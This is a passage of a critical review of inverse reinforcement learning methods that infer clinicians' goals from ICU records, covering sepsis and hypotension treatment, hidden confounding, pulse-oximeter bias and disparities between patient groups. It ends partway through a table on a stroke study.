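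A wrong reward is harder to catch when it looks sensible. The algorithm put the boundary at 47, which was interpreted as the danger that the doctor acts to prevent. A boundary of 65 would have matched the guideline, and 55 would have matched the level at which a doctor might act. Each interpretation is plausible, but if reviewers could have accepted any of these numbers, their acceptance of 47 is weak evidence that it is right.

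An expert's approval is stronger evidence for a reward if he would rarely approve of a wrong one. Suppose that half of the rewards such methods produce are roughly right, and that he accepts 95% of those. If he also accepts 80% of the wrong ones because they look sensible, his approval raises the chance that a reward is right from 50% to only 54%. If he accepts just 10% of the wrong ones, it raises the chance to 90%. We can't tell from the study which rate is closer to the truth, because he saw only one reward and knew where it came from. A better test would be to mix the inferred reward with altered versions, for example with the boundaries moved or the roles of lactate and heart rate swapped, and ask several doctors to pick out the real one.

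Unrecorded signs can produce this kind of plausible error. Suppose a doctor decides on vasopressors mainly by whether the patient looks grey, and grey patients usually have low blood pressure. The readable reward will penalise low pressure heavily. A reviewer will approve, since low pressure is a good reason to give the drug, and the table of rewards won't show that the doctor was responding to the patient's colour. The reviewer could notice the omission only by asking what is missing from the table. Clinicians had also helped choose the five measurements, so the method could not have revealed a goal outside that list.

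Chang and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they compared their curves with clinical guidelines and a reward that clinicians had designed. They counted a curve as a success where it agreed with medical knowledge, but called it an artefact of the model where it rewarded a systolic pressure of around 200 or very low oxygen in the blood. They are very likely right about both. But if disagreement always counts as an artefact, the comparison can never show that doctors behave differently from the guidelines.

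This matters most for the researchers' stated reason for studying goals. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether clinicians' true goals match their stated ones, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez hoped to measure the agreement between behaviour and intention. An expert who judges the inferred goals by the stated ones can't settle that question. If doctors really did aim for a blood-pressure target out of habit, to the patient's detriment, an accurate reward would look wrong to the expert. Rejecting that reward might be the right decision for someone who only needs a safe one for a treatment algorithm, but anyone who wants to know what doctors value would lose the finding.

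### Stable extremes and a mixture of doctors

When Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez ran their method repeatedly, the same combinations kept appearing among the highest and lowest rewards, but the order of the small and intermediate rewards varied. The creatinine penalties that the intensivist rejected were among the small and intermediate ones.

At the extremes, the reward is low for low blood pressure with little urine and a fast heart, and high for the opposite, as nearly all doctors would expect. To rank doctors' goals, an analyst needs the trade-offs in the middle, such as whether to accept a lower pressure in return for better urine output. Yu and colleagues' ventilator study had the same weakness, with two very different sets of weights almost tied. Stability across runs is also limited reassurance, because each run uses the same kind of patient records and the same way of simulating treatment,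 so a bias from an unrecorded sign would reappear every time.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that doctors base several of their decisions on factors missing from the data, and that the "clinician policy" in their study mixes many people's decisions. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* lists the corresponding assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning in medicine: clinicians act optimally or nearly so, their behaviour follows one coherent reward, and the records cover enough of their decisions.

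The second assumption can fail even if every doctor is consistent. For example, two doctors might see equal numbers of similar patients. One gives a vasopressor whenever pressure falls below 65, and the other waits until it falls below 55. When pressure is between 55 and 65, patients in the pooled data get the drug half of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the reward inferred from this data implies indifference in that range, since ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, although neither doctor is indifferent.

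If the records identified the doctors, differences between them might help an analyst infer what they wanted. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward shared by two experts can be recovered from their behavior, up to a constant, if their actions have sufficiently different effects or they discount the future differently. Doctors at two hospitals with different equipment might meet the first condition. But the analyst would have to know that both groups wanted the same thing, which is part of what the analyst is trying to find out. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez say their method could include new variables and specific decision-makers as the data become available.

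Doshi-Velez later co-wrote *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which notes that clinicians often find learned treatment models hard to interpret. Its framework identifies a few clinical situations in which doctors make very different choices, traces what followed each choice, and makes recommendations for those situations only. A doctor can examine a few such decisions more closely than 243 combinations of measurements. Still, doctors may have treated patients in the same recorded situation differently because they saw differences at the bedside that were not in the records.

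## Decisions explained by predicted patient outcomes

Doctors often choose a treatment by asking what would happen to the patient under each option. In *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) used predicted answers to that question in a method for inferring a doctor's objective from recorded decisions. The method represents the objective as a set of weights on the predicted results of treatment, such as tumour size and the severity of side effects. They hoped hospitals could use the weights to audit their policies and see which doctors treat a disease more aggressively.

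This form makes it harder for a reward to restate the policy, as Lee and colleagues' reward could. A high dose can score well only through its predicted effects on the patient. But the weights then depend on those predictions being right.

### From a patient's history to a set of weights

The method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the patient's next measurements under each possible treatment. The model uses the whole recorded history h, including earlier treatments, because doctors respond to trends as well as to the latest reading.
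2. Define the reward for treatment a as a weighted sum of these predictions: R(h, a) = w₁ × (outcome 1 predicted under a) + w₂ × (outcome 2 predicted under a) + … Unwanted outcomes should get negative weights.
3. Add up the predicted outcomes of the treatments that doctors actually gave, to get the doctors' feature expectations.
4. Starting from random weights, search for weights whose best policy has similar totals, as in other apprenticeship learning. In each round, set the new weights equal to the gap between the doctors' totals and the closest totals reached so far. If the doctors' patients had smaller tumours, for instance, the new weights penalise tumour size. Stop when the gap falls below 0.001, or after 50 rounds, and keep the weights whose policy came closest.

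Unlike Lee and colleagues' search, this one can start anywhere, because the outcome model predicts the patient's next condition after any treatment. The model may be inaccurate, though, for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

### Tumour size against side effects

In this invented example, a doctor decides once for each of three patients whether to treat them. Tumour size and side effects are both scored from 0 to 1, and she wants both to be low. She gives tumour size a weight of u and side effects a weight of 1 − u. She treats a patient if u times the reduction in tumour size exceeds (1 − u) times the increase in side effects.

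| Patient | Tumour, if treated | Side effects, if treated | Decision | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | +0.10 | Treat | u above 0.33 |
| B | −0.10 | +0.20 | Don't treat | u below 0.67 |
| C | −0.10 | +0.10 | Don't treat | u below 0.50 |

Together, the decisions imply that u is between 0.33 and 0.50, so side effects matter more to her. Adding patients like A would not narrow this range, so the analyst needs patients with different trade-offs.

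The range also depends on the units. If the analyst measures tumours in units twice as large, every change in the second column halves. The same three decisions then put u between 0.50 and 0.67, which makes the tumour seem to matter more.

Bica and colleagues interpret a larger weight on the tumour as a sign of aggressive treatment, but this interpretation is safe only for comparing doctors whose weights are on the same scale. In their simulator, one treatment lowers the next tumour reading by 0.05 and raises side effects by about 0.033, after scaling. If the two weights sum to 1, an expert who looked one step ahead would treat whenever the tumour weight, u, exceeded 0.4, so even an expert who weighted the tumour and side effects equally would always treat.

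### Recovering weights that the researchers chose

Nobody knows the true weights of real doctors, so Bica and colleagues first simulated 10,000 patients and an expert whose weights they had set. Tumour size and side effects each depended on the previous five steps. When the true weights were 0.3 on the tumour and 0.7 on side effects, their method's estimates were the closest over ten runs. Another method, which predicted the patient's next condition with an ordinary neural network, also gave side effects more weight, but its estimates varied much more between runs. A version that used only the current readings failed to recover the weights.

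They also measured how well each method's policy matched the expert's decisions:

| Method | Match, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Match, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bica and colleagues' method | 81.8% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary prediction from the history | 77.8% | 70.2% |
| Ordinary prediction from current readings | 62.5% | 61.4% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Lee and colleagues' method, with history | 76.3% | 67.5% |

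With the first pair of weights, the new method's policy earned a total reward of −2.89, close to the expert's −2.72. The version without history earned −3.78.

These are good results, though the simulator favours methods that use history because its patients' outcomes depend on five earlier steps. More importantly, the expert acted only on variables in the data. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover weights when the data contain everything the expert used, but not how well it would work with a doctor who sees more than the record contains.

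### Why doctors gave antibiotics

Bica and colleagues then applied the method to 6,631 MIMIC-III patients who had received antibiotics in intensive care. It gave the largest weight to temperature and the second largest to white blood cell count. The policy matched 83.4% of decisions, against 77.5% for ordinary prediction from the history and 73.5% for Lee and colleagues' method.

Bica and colleagues note that these weights agree with medical guidelines. Fever and a high white cell count can indicate a serious infection, and doctors often stop antibiotics when both return to normal. But in this explanation doctors use temperature as a sign of infection, whereas the reward makes lowering it the goal. A doctor who only wanted a lower temperature could give paracetamol. Bica and colleagues say the model simply identifies the factors driving the decisions, which is a more modest claim than saying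 it finds what doctors want.

A linear reward also fits these two measurements badly. A weight that makes a fall from 39°C to 37°C good makes a fall from 37°C to 35°C equally good, though a low temperature can also be a bad sign in sepsis. Bica and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to linear rewards and suggest using medical knowledge to define nonlinear ones.

Everyone in the data also received antibiotics at some point, so the study has no patients whose doctors considered the drugs but never prescribed them. Those decisions would have helped show how doctors weigh the risk of unnecessary treatment. Some reasons for withholding antibiotics would be hard to include even with those patients. For example, a doctor may withhold an antibiotic to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, which mostly benefits other patients, and a reward based on the treated patient's measurements doesn't account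 for that benefit.

### Recorded and hidden confounding

Bica and colleagues adjust for confounding by patients' recorded histories. In their example, a doctor treats when a tumour has been growing for several time steps, and patients with such tumours are also more likely to have severe side effects. Comparing treated and untreated patients without accounting for tumour growth would make the treatment appear to cause the side effects. Because the data include the tumour's growth, an analyst can compare treated and untreated patients with similar histories.

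For this adjustment they used the Counterfactual Recurrent Network, which Bica and other colleagues had introduced in *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (2020). One part of the network summarises the patient's history, and another predicts from the summary which treatment the doctor chose. Training pushes the first part towards summaries that predict the patient's outcome but not the treatment. The aim is for treated and untreated patients to look alike in the summary, as they would in a trial.

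This balancing may not help much. In *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared models with and without it on simulated tumours. The models performed similarly when confounding was mild, but those without balancing did better in most cases when confounding was strong. Balancing did not help on partly simulated MIMIC-III data either. Bica and colleagues' advantage over ordinary prediction may therefore come from something else, such as the design or tuning of the networks.

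Balancing cannot correct for hidden confounders. Two patients with the same recorded history get the same summary, even if one looks grey and the record omits it. Bica and colleagues rule out hidden confounders by assuming that "we observe all variables affecting the action assignment and potential outcomes". They add that their causal assumptions "do not constrain the batch IRL set-up". That is true in the sense that the algorithm will still run and return weights if the assumptions fail, but those weights will not represent the clinicians' objectives.

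For example, suppose the doctor treats patients with patient A's history mainly when she has an unrecorded reason to expect fast growth. Without treatment, these patients' tumours would have grown more than other patients', so the data understate the benefit of treatment as 0.05 instead of 0.20. Her decision to treat A now implies that u is above 0.67, while her decision about C still implies that it is below 0.50. No weights fit both decisions, so she looks inconsistent. If the data contained only patients like A, the analyst would conclude that she cares at least twice as much about the tumour as about side effects, when she actually cares less about the tumour. With stronger confounding, treated tumours would appear to grow faster than untreated ones, and only weights that favoured larger tumours or worse side effects could explain her decision.

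Correct average effects would not fully solve this, as the example of the hundred patients showed, because the doctor's beliefs also matter. If she thinks a drug shrinks tumours by 0.20 and it really shrinks them by 0.05, even a perfect outcome model produces the same inflated weight. Bica and colleagues say they describe how doctors effectively behave, without assuming that doctors make these calculations. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that a large weight may reflect a mistaken belief about a drug rather than a strong preference.

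Benac and colleagues applied their measure of missing information to the treatment of low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV. With 14 clinical variables and the time, an ordinary inferred reward matched only 63.2% of decisions. The average adjustment needed to make the doctors look nearly optimal was 5.63, compared with 13.66 when the data contained only the time. The recorded variables clearly explain a lot, but a good deal remains unexplained, which may reflect bedside knowledge or disagreement among doctors.

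*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates an intensive-care unit in which unrecorded judgment leads doctors to treat high-risk patients more aggressively than others with the same recorded condition. A correction called proximal learning, which relies on recorded traces of the hidden factor, gave consistently smaller errors from the second hour onwards. If no such traces exist, the correction can't be used, but an analyst can still run a sensitivity analysis to find how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

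### Inferring a limit from what doctors avoid

Some objectives are more like limits than trade-offs. A doctor may refuse to exceed a certain dose however much the patient's blood pressure would improve. A weighted sum cannot represent such a limit, because a large enough improvement always outweighs the harm. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as known and infers the limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this task from inferring a reward.

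Suppose the reward depends only on blood pressure and rises until the pressure reaches 70 mmHg. A model predicts a pressure of 62 mmHg at a vasopressor dose of 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, 66 at 0.4 and 70 at 0.8. Doctors often give 0.4 and never give 0.8. If they are maximising this reward, something must be stopping them from giving the higher dose, so the analyst infers a limit between 0.4 and 0.8. If the model had predicted no improvement beyond 0.4, the absence of higher doses would not be evidence of a limit.

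In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) apply this reasoning to simulated robots. They look for small changes to an expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treat them as examples of what the expert was not allowed to do. This requires experts who would have made those changes if they could.

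Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, applied the idea to sepsis. An existing reinforcement-learning policy recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 in 7.44% of cases, while doctors gave them in 2.27%. Fang and colleagues wanted to learn the doctors' restraint from the records of 14,313 MIMIC-III patients. They took a reward based on an organ failure score and proceeded as follows:

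1. Train a model on the records to generate treatments and patients' responses, given a target for the total reward.
2. Set the target very high and generate courses of treatment. Label these as violations, on the theory that only a policy that ignores the limits would aim so high.
3. Train a second model to give a high cost to the generated courses and a low cost to the doctors' own.
4. Learn a policy that maximises the reward while keeping the expected total cost below a threshold.

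The labels in step 2 are unreliable. Fang and colleagues checked the generated treatments and found that most were within the acceptable range and only some were inappropriate. The second model therefore learns partly to tell generated treatments from real ones, whether or not the generated ones break a rule.

The final policy never recommended a vasopressor dose above 0.11. Fang and colleagues present this as a sensible middle course, because a policy trained with a limit they wrote by hand recommended almost no drug. But 0.11 can't be a limit that doctors follow, since they report that typical doses run from 0.1 to 0.2 and that doctors exceeded 0.9 in 1.71% of cases. A policy's highest dose is evidently a poor guide to its limit, because the policy trained with the hand-written limit of 1.0 never went above 0.0011.

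The published errors are also hard to reconcile. Fang and colleagues report a typical vasopressor error of 1.13 relative to doctors' doses, and 0.32 for a policy of never giving the drug. If both errors were measured on the same data and in the same units, a policy with a maximum dose of 0.11 could not have an error above about 0.34.

The best policy under a limit on expected total cost also maximises the reward minus some multiple of that cost. The inferred cost therefore acts as another term in the reward, and an analyst who sees only the doctors' decisions cannot tell whether the doctors are following a rule or weighing a harm against other outcomes.

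### Other reasons for avoiding a dose

In the invented example, doctors may avoid a dose of 0.8 because they think it is unsafe for anyone. Or the hospital might require a consultant's approval for it, and no consultant is there at night. Or these patients' fingers may already have turned blue from lack of blood, and nobody recorded it. In all three cases, the same dose is missing from the data, even though it has a higher predicted reward.

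The predicted outcomes may be wrong. If the model overstates the benefit of a dose of 0.8, doctors may avoid that dose because it would not help, but the algorithm will infer a medical rule against it. With vasopressors, confounding usually has the opposite effect and makes high doses look useless. The analyst then sees no reason to expect doctors to use them, so a real limit on the dose can go unnoticed.

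An unrecorded reason can also affect only some patients. Suppose that doctors stop at 0.4 when a patient's fingers turn blue, which happens more often to patients with diabetes. The data include diabetes but not the condition of the fingers. A single diabetic patient who received more than 0.4 would rule out a strict limit at that dose for diabetic patients. A graded cost, like Fang and colleagues', would instead moderately penalize high doses for every patient with diabetes. A policy that followed it could withhold the drug from diabetic patients with healthy fingers, even though the same doctors would have given it to them.

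## Sepsis care compared between patient groups

In the diabetes example, doctors appeared to have a rule about one group because an unrecorded sign was more common in that group. If the groups were women and men, or Black and White patients, the same pattern would look like discrimination. Some researchers look for such differences by learning how doctors treat one group, then checking whether patients with similar records in another group get the same care.

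Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, tried to do this for sepsis. Earlier studies had reported differences in sepsis outcomes by sex and race, and one had found that severely ill women were less likely than men to get life support such as a ventilator. Two workshop abstracts from 2022 had announced the project. *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed inferring a reward function, learning a policy from it and checking whether policies differed by sex and race. *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment by Learning the Expert Policy* proposed applying a learned policy to other patients and comparing it with their real treatment. Both also proposed looking for changes in care after new national guidelines, but neither gave results.

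### Applying one group's policy to another

Jeong and colleagues used 9,306 sepsis cases from MIMIC-IV, all in patients first admitted to the medical intensive care unit. The hourly data run from 24 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis to 48 hours after. They also used data on 54,594 patients from Mass General Brigham, a network of 12 New England hospitals. These patients had developed sepsis before they came to hospital. Their data cover the first 72 hours after arrival in the emergency room or intensive care, and include insurance and year of admission.

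The state has 40 variables, mostly vital signs and laboratory results. The actions are doses of fluid and vasopressor, either as exact amounts or as the AI Clinician's 25 combinations. The researchers proposed three ways to learn a policy: imitation, inverse reinforcement learning followed by offline reinforcement learning, and an adversarial method similar to the one that Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez adapted. The comparison then works like this:

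1. Train the model on one group, such as men.
2. Give it the women's recorded conditions. It returns the doses that men with those records would probably have received.
3. Measure the distance between these doses and the ones the women actually received.

One proposed distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that men with a certain record get a vasopressor 40% of the time and women with the same record get it 30% of the time. The divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.022. If women got the drug 50% of the time, the divergence would be 0.020. These values are almost the same, so an analyst also has to look at the doses to see which group gets more of the drug.

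The distance also needs a baseline. A model trained on men makes errors even on men outside its training data, so only the additional error on women could be evidence of different treatment.

### A design and a plot

The published results do not include the comparison between patient groups. The imitation model predicted the 25 dose combinations with an AUC of 0.83. Its typical error was 0.68 standard deviations for fluid and 0.41 for vasopressor, compared with about 1 for guessing the average dose every time. Jeong and colleagues left the numerical distance between groups and the results for the other two learning methods to future work.

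They plotted the doses each group received over time. Women tended to get less vasopressor than men, but similar amounts of fluid until late in treatment. Racial groups differed in both. The plots show raw doses, not adjusted for how ill the patients were. If the doses are not per kilogram of body weight, women's lower average weight could explain some of the gap between women and men.

The accuracy figures may also be inflated. As Jeong and colleagues describe it, the imitation network takes in a patient's whole series of measurements at once and returns the doses for every hour. It can therefore predict the dose at hour 20 using the blood pressure at hour 30, which the doctor did not yet have when choosing that dose.

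It is also unclear how much of the reward their algorithm would infer. They describe a reward built from outcomes they chose, with penalties for death and for very low or very high blood pressure. If they use the same hand-written reward for every group, the comparison can't reveal a difference in objectives.

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) compared care between patient groups, using 6,224 patients with sepsis and 4,488 with low blood pressure from MIMIC-IV. For each condition they inferred one reward function from all patients, discarded the half of the treatment courses that departed furthest from it, and inferred the reward again from the rest. They then calculated how far each patient's treatment fell short of the best action under this "consensus" reward.

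In sepsis, the shortfall did not differ significantly between groups. In low blood pressure, it was 0.0098 larger for Black patients than for White patients (p = 0.026), on a scale where each state's reward lies between −1 and 1. The paper's introduction reports the racial difference for sepsis, but its results and discussion report it for low blood pressure. Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit more from the consensus treatment. They suggest that sepsis has clearer guidelines, which leave less room for bias.

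This is weak evidence. The difference is tiny, and the researchers made sixteen overall comparisons between groups, of which about one would look significant by chance. White patients made up 86% of the low-blood-pressure data, so the consensus largely reflects how doctors treat White patients, and care that departs from it is not necessarily worse. The discarded treatment courses were no more likely than the others to end in death in hospital. The study uses one reward function for every group, so it can show at most that some patients' treatment departs from a common standard, and it cannot compare separate objectives for Black and White patients.

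### From a different policy to a different intent

Suppose a later study finds that women get much less vasopressor than the men's policy predicts. We could conclude that doctors want something different for women only if three other claims were true. The gap must be larger than the model's ordinary errors. Men and women with the same recorded state must have been in the same condition, as far as the doctors could tell. And the doctors must have had the same treatments available for both, and the same beliefs about what those treatments would do. A doctor who wrongly thinks a drug works less well in women may undertreat them while wanting them to survive just as much as men.

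The second claim is the easiest to get wrong. In the example of the 100 patients, the clinician gave the vasopressor only to the 40 who looked grey. Suppose a second group of 100 patients has the same recorded state, but only 25 look grey, and she treats those 25. A policy learned on the first group predicts that 40% of the second group will get the drug, so she appears to be withholding it from the second group.

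The inferred objectives differ more between the two groups than the policies do, even though the clinician gives survival a weight of 10 for every patient. Using the drug's average effect from a trial, the calculation gives a survival weight of 1.4 for her decisions in the first group. In the second group, the average effect is +3.5 percentage points and the same calculation gives a weight of −17, which would suggest that she wants those patients to die.

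Unrecorded severity can differ between groups because some people reach a doctor later than others. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, studied heart failure in a New York hospital system. Black and Asian patients tended to start care at a more severe stage than White patients, and Black patients saw heart-failure providers 10% less often than equally ill White patients. Chiang and colleagues prove that a model that doesn't account for these disparities will underestimate how ill the disadvantaged group is. When symptoms are ambiguous, the model's estimates rely on a typical severity for all patients, which is too low for people who usually arrive late.

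Documentation can also differ between patient groups. *Differences in Arterial Blood Gas Testing by Race and Sex* (Matos, Alwakeel and colleagues, 2025) examined 184,178 intensive-care admissions at 161 American hospitals, including those in MIMIC-IV. An arterial blood gas test measures oxygen directly in a sample from an artery. After adjustment for severity, hospital and age, the odds of having the test were 14% lower for Black patients than for White patients, and 7% lower for women than for men. Black patients and women also waited longer for their first test.

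These delays affect the data a model learns from. Jeong and colleagues filled in the hours before a first measurement with the average value, and Bovenzi and colleagues used a normal value. A patient who waits longer for a test therefore looks average or healthy in the data for longer. If a doctor treats him early because she can see that he is struggling, she appears in the data to have given a drug to someone who did not need it.

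### When the oximeter reads high

Recorded measurements can also be less accurate for some patient groups than for others. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying, and skin pigment affects the reading. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) compared oximeter readings with blood tests in 24,504 patients with COVID-19. In 18.3% of Black patients and 13.0% of White patients, at least one blood test showed an oxygen saturation below 88% while the oximeter showed 92–96%. A 2024 review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, found some inaccuracy related to ethnicity in 17 of 18 retrospective studies.

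Most of this research uses recorded race as a stand-in for skin tone. Daniel Martin and colleagues instead measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer, as HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026) reports. They tested five oximeters on 903 patients in English intensive-care units. According to HealthDay's *Higher Peripheral Oxygen Saturation Measures Seen With Darker Skin Tone* (2026), readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with darker skin. Differences this small can matter because doctors act on thresholds. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the devices still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin.

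Patients with the same recorded state can therefore differ in their actual condition. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* examined 748 adults with COVID-19 when they moved to intensive care. Their oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but median oxygen saturation in blood tests was 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in those classified as Black or mixed, and 91.6% in those classified as Indian or Pakistani. The patients with lower oxygen were also breathing faster, so an analyst who included breathing rate in the state would capture part of the difference.

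In *Assessment of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Oxygen Supplementation Among Patients*, Gottlieb and colleagues (2022) studied 3,069 MIMIC-IV patients and found that oximeters read 0.9 points higher in Black patients than in White patients with the same blood oxygen. Black, Asian and Hispanic patients also received less supplemental oxygen than White patients. After the researchers controlled for the oximeter's error, race and ethnicity were no longer associated with the amount of oxygen given.

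In a hypothetical example of how this affects an inferred objective, a doctor gives extra oxygen whenever the oximeter reads below 92%. Two patients have a true saturation of 90%, but the oximeter reads 91% for the White patient and 93% for the Black patient, so only the White patient gets oxygen. An analyst who uses oximeter readings as the state finds the same policy for both groups, which is correct about the doctor's intent but misses the unequal care. An analyst who uses blood tests finds the unequal care but may wrongly attribute it to the doctor's intent. In sepsis, a falsely high reading could also affect fluid doses, because doctors worry about fluid collecting in the lungs.

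Chiang and colleagues' model can estimate group differences in severity at arrival, speed of decline and frequency of visits, but only if a given severity produces the same readings in every group. Without that assumption, higher readings in one group could mean that its patients are healthier or that the device reads high for them. The readings alone can't distinguish these explanations, even with more records of the same type. Blood tests can, but doctors order them unevenly.

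### Explaining a real difference away

With so many possible explanations, an analyst could dismiss any gap between groups by appealing to something unrecorded, which can be just as wrong. Suppose forty of the hundred patients in the second group had looked grey, as in the first group, and the clinician had treated 25 and dismissed the complaints of the other 15. The share treated would still be 25%, and her defenders could still say that fewer patients in this group looked ill, but three more patients would die than if she had treated all forty.

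Low survival among untreated patients is a reason to suspect that some of them needed treatment. If the clinician had treated every grey patient, 95% of the untreated patients would have survived. With 15 grey patients left untreated, 86% survive. However, the untreated patients might have had a worse outlook for another reason, such as untreated heart disease, and the records might not be enough to rule that out either.

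Anyone who appeals to an unrecorded factor should therefore say what it is and how much its frequency would have to differ between the groups. In this example, greyness would have to affect 25% of one group and 40% of the other, which an observer at the bedside could check. Gottlieb and colleagues met this standard by naming the oximeter's error and measuring it in the same patients. They estimated that the error accounted for a difference of 0.157 in oxygen flow, but the gaps between White patients and the other groups were larger, at 0.24 to 0.29. Another cause may account for the rest, and with only 207 Black patients the study could easily have missed it. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review, describes the evidence on how undetected low oxygen affects treatment as only suggestive.

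Adjusting for more variables can also hide unequal care. If doctors take Black patients' symptoms less seriously, they may order fewer tests and then give less treatment. A model that includes test orders in the state will compare these patients with White patients who had few tests because doctors considered them less ill, so the measured difference in treatment will shrink.

### What would separate the explanations

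Jeong and colleagues' design can deal with some of the alternatives. If the model is accurate, differences in the 40 recorded variables cannot explain a gap. Their restriction to the medical unit removes most sepsis that follows surgery. All the MIMIC-IV patients were in one hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot explain a gap there, and the Mass General Brigham data at least begin when the patient arrives. None of this deals with severity that nobody recorded, time spent ill at home, uneven testing, faulty readings, or agreed limits on treatment. Researchers would need further data for each:

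| Possible explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Unrecorded severity | A bedside rating of every patient before treatment |
| Later arrival | The time of the first symptoms, and ambulance records |
| Uneven documentation | Tests on a fixed schedule for everyone |
| Measurement error | Paired oximeter and blood readings, with measured skin tone |
| Agreed limits on treatment | The date and content of each agreement |
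| Different options | Staffing, beds and drugs available at the time |

Researchers could test the doctors themselves by giving them written cases that are identical except for the patient's sex or race, assigned at random. Every doctor would then have the same clinical information, so unrecorded differences in severity could not explain a gap in treatment. Different beliefs about how the patients would respond still could, so the doctors would also have to estimate each patient's chance of survival with and without the drug. If a doctor gave the same estimates for two patients but chose the drug for only one, that would be much stronger evidence of a different objective than a gap between two learned policies. However, doctors may choose more carefully on paper than at the bedside.

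## Severity and comfort care mistaken for treatment rules

Unrecorded severity and agreed limits on treatment can make care look unequal between two groups of patients, and can also cause a model to learn the wrong treatment rules for all patients. As in the example of the hundred patients, a model without data on how ill patients are may learn that a helpful drug does harm. When a patient moves to comfort care, doctors stop the vasopressor because their aim has changed, but a model may learn to stop it for anyone with similar measurements.

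Severity is a fact about the patient's body, so better measurement could in principle solve that problem. The problem of comfort care would remain, because two patients who are ill in exactly the same way can want different things.

### Shock and milder illness in one state

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that this kind of learning is biased against aggressive treatment, and traced the bias to states that contain patients of very different severity. They used 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and a variant of the standard sepsis pipeline, with a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death.

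Suppose one state contains 100 patients in septic shock and 100 milder cases. Doctors give a vasopressor to 90 of the patients in shock and 10 of the others. The drug cuts deaths in shock from 50% to 40% and does not change the 5% death rate among the milder cases. Overall, 36.5% of treated patients die, compared with 9.5% of untreated patients. An algorithm given only the state will recommend withholding the drug from everyone in it, although the drug would save one in ten of the patients in shock.

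The records contain this difference, unlike the greyness, but the clustering loses it. Ordinary clustering weights all variables about equally, so two patients with very different lactate can share a state because they match on twenty minor measurements. Liu and colleagues instead looked for the weighted sums of variables that correlated most strongly with the doctor's action, the patient's survival and the diagnosis of sepsis or septic shock. They then clustered patients on the five best sums into 200 states.

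The new states were more uniform than those from ordinary clustering. In the 15 states with the most septic shock, patients with and without shock received much more similar vasopressor doses. Part of this improvement was to be expected, because the method searched for variables associated with the doses, and the definition of septic shock requires that a patient has received vasopressors. All the published policies use the new states, so it is unclear how much of the bias the change removed.

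The trade-off is that when the states predict the dose better, fewer similar patients with different doses remain to compare, and doctors are more likely to have treated those patients differently for a reason missing from the data.

Some results suggest that the bias persisted. A policy of no vasopressor and minimal fluid had an estimated value about as high as that of the doctors' policy, and the learned policy's fluid doses were closer to that policy's than to the doctors'. In septic shock, however, the learned policy chose the largest fluid volumes more often than doctors did, so it did not always favor less treatment.

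Liu and colleagues also repeated the learning on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how certain each recommendation was. They judged 69.9% of doctors' actions suboptimal with 99% confidence. But resampling measures only the effect of chance, and all 100 versions share the same confounding. They concede that doctors who know more than the model would probably get better outcomes than it would, even though the doctors' estimated value is lower, so we can't infer from the 69.9% how often doctors were wrong.

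In a further experiment, the researchers added a reward for every fall in the patient's predicted risk of death, and the share of rejected actions dropped from 69.9% to 64.0%. They suggest that this reward may be closer to what doctors want. The evidence for this is thin, because the reward is nearly the same as the bonuses for progress that leave the best policy unchanged. The drop may instead come from giving the algorithm more frequent feedback.

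### Apparent gains in stroke

Severity can also make a learned policy look better than it is. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used a Korean stroke registry to learn a policy for choosing each patient's clot-preventing drugs, with or without a statin. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients. The reward depended on disability three months after the stroke, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery.

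Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts that did not include treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation in disability. The corrected reward counts only the difference between actual and predicted disability, so a score of 3 is a success for a patient who was expected to score 4 and a failure for one who was expected to score 1.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p |
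|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
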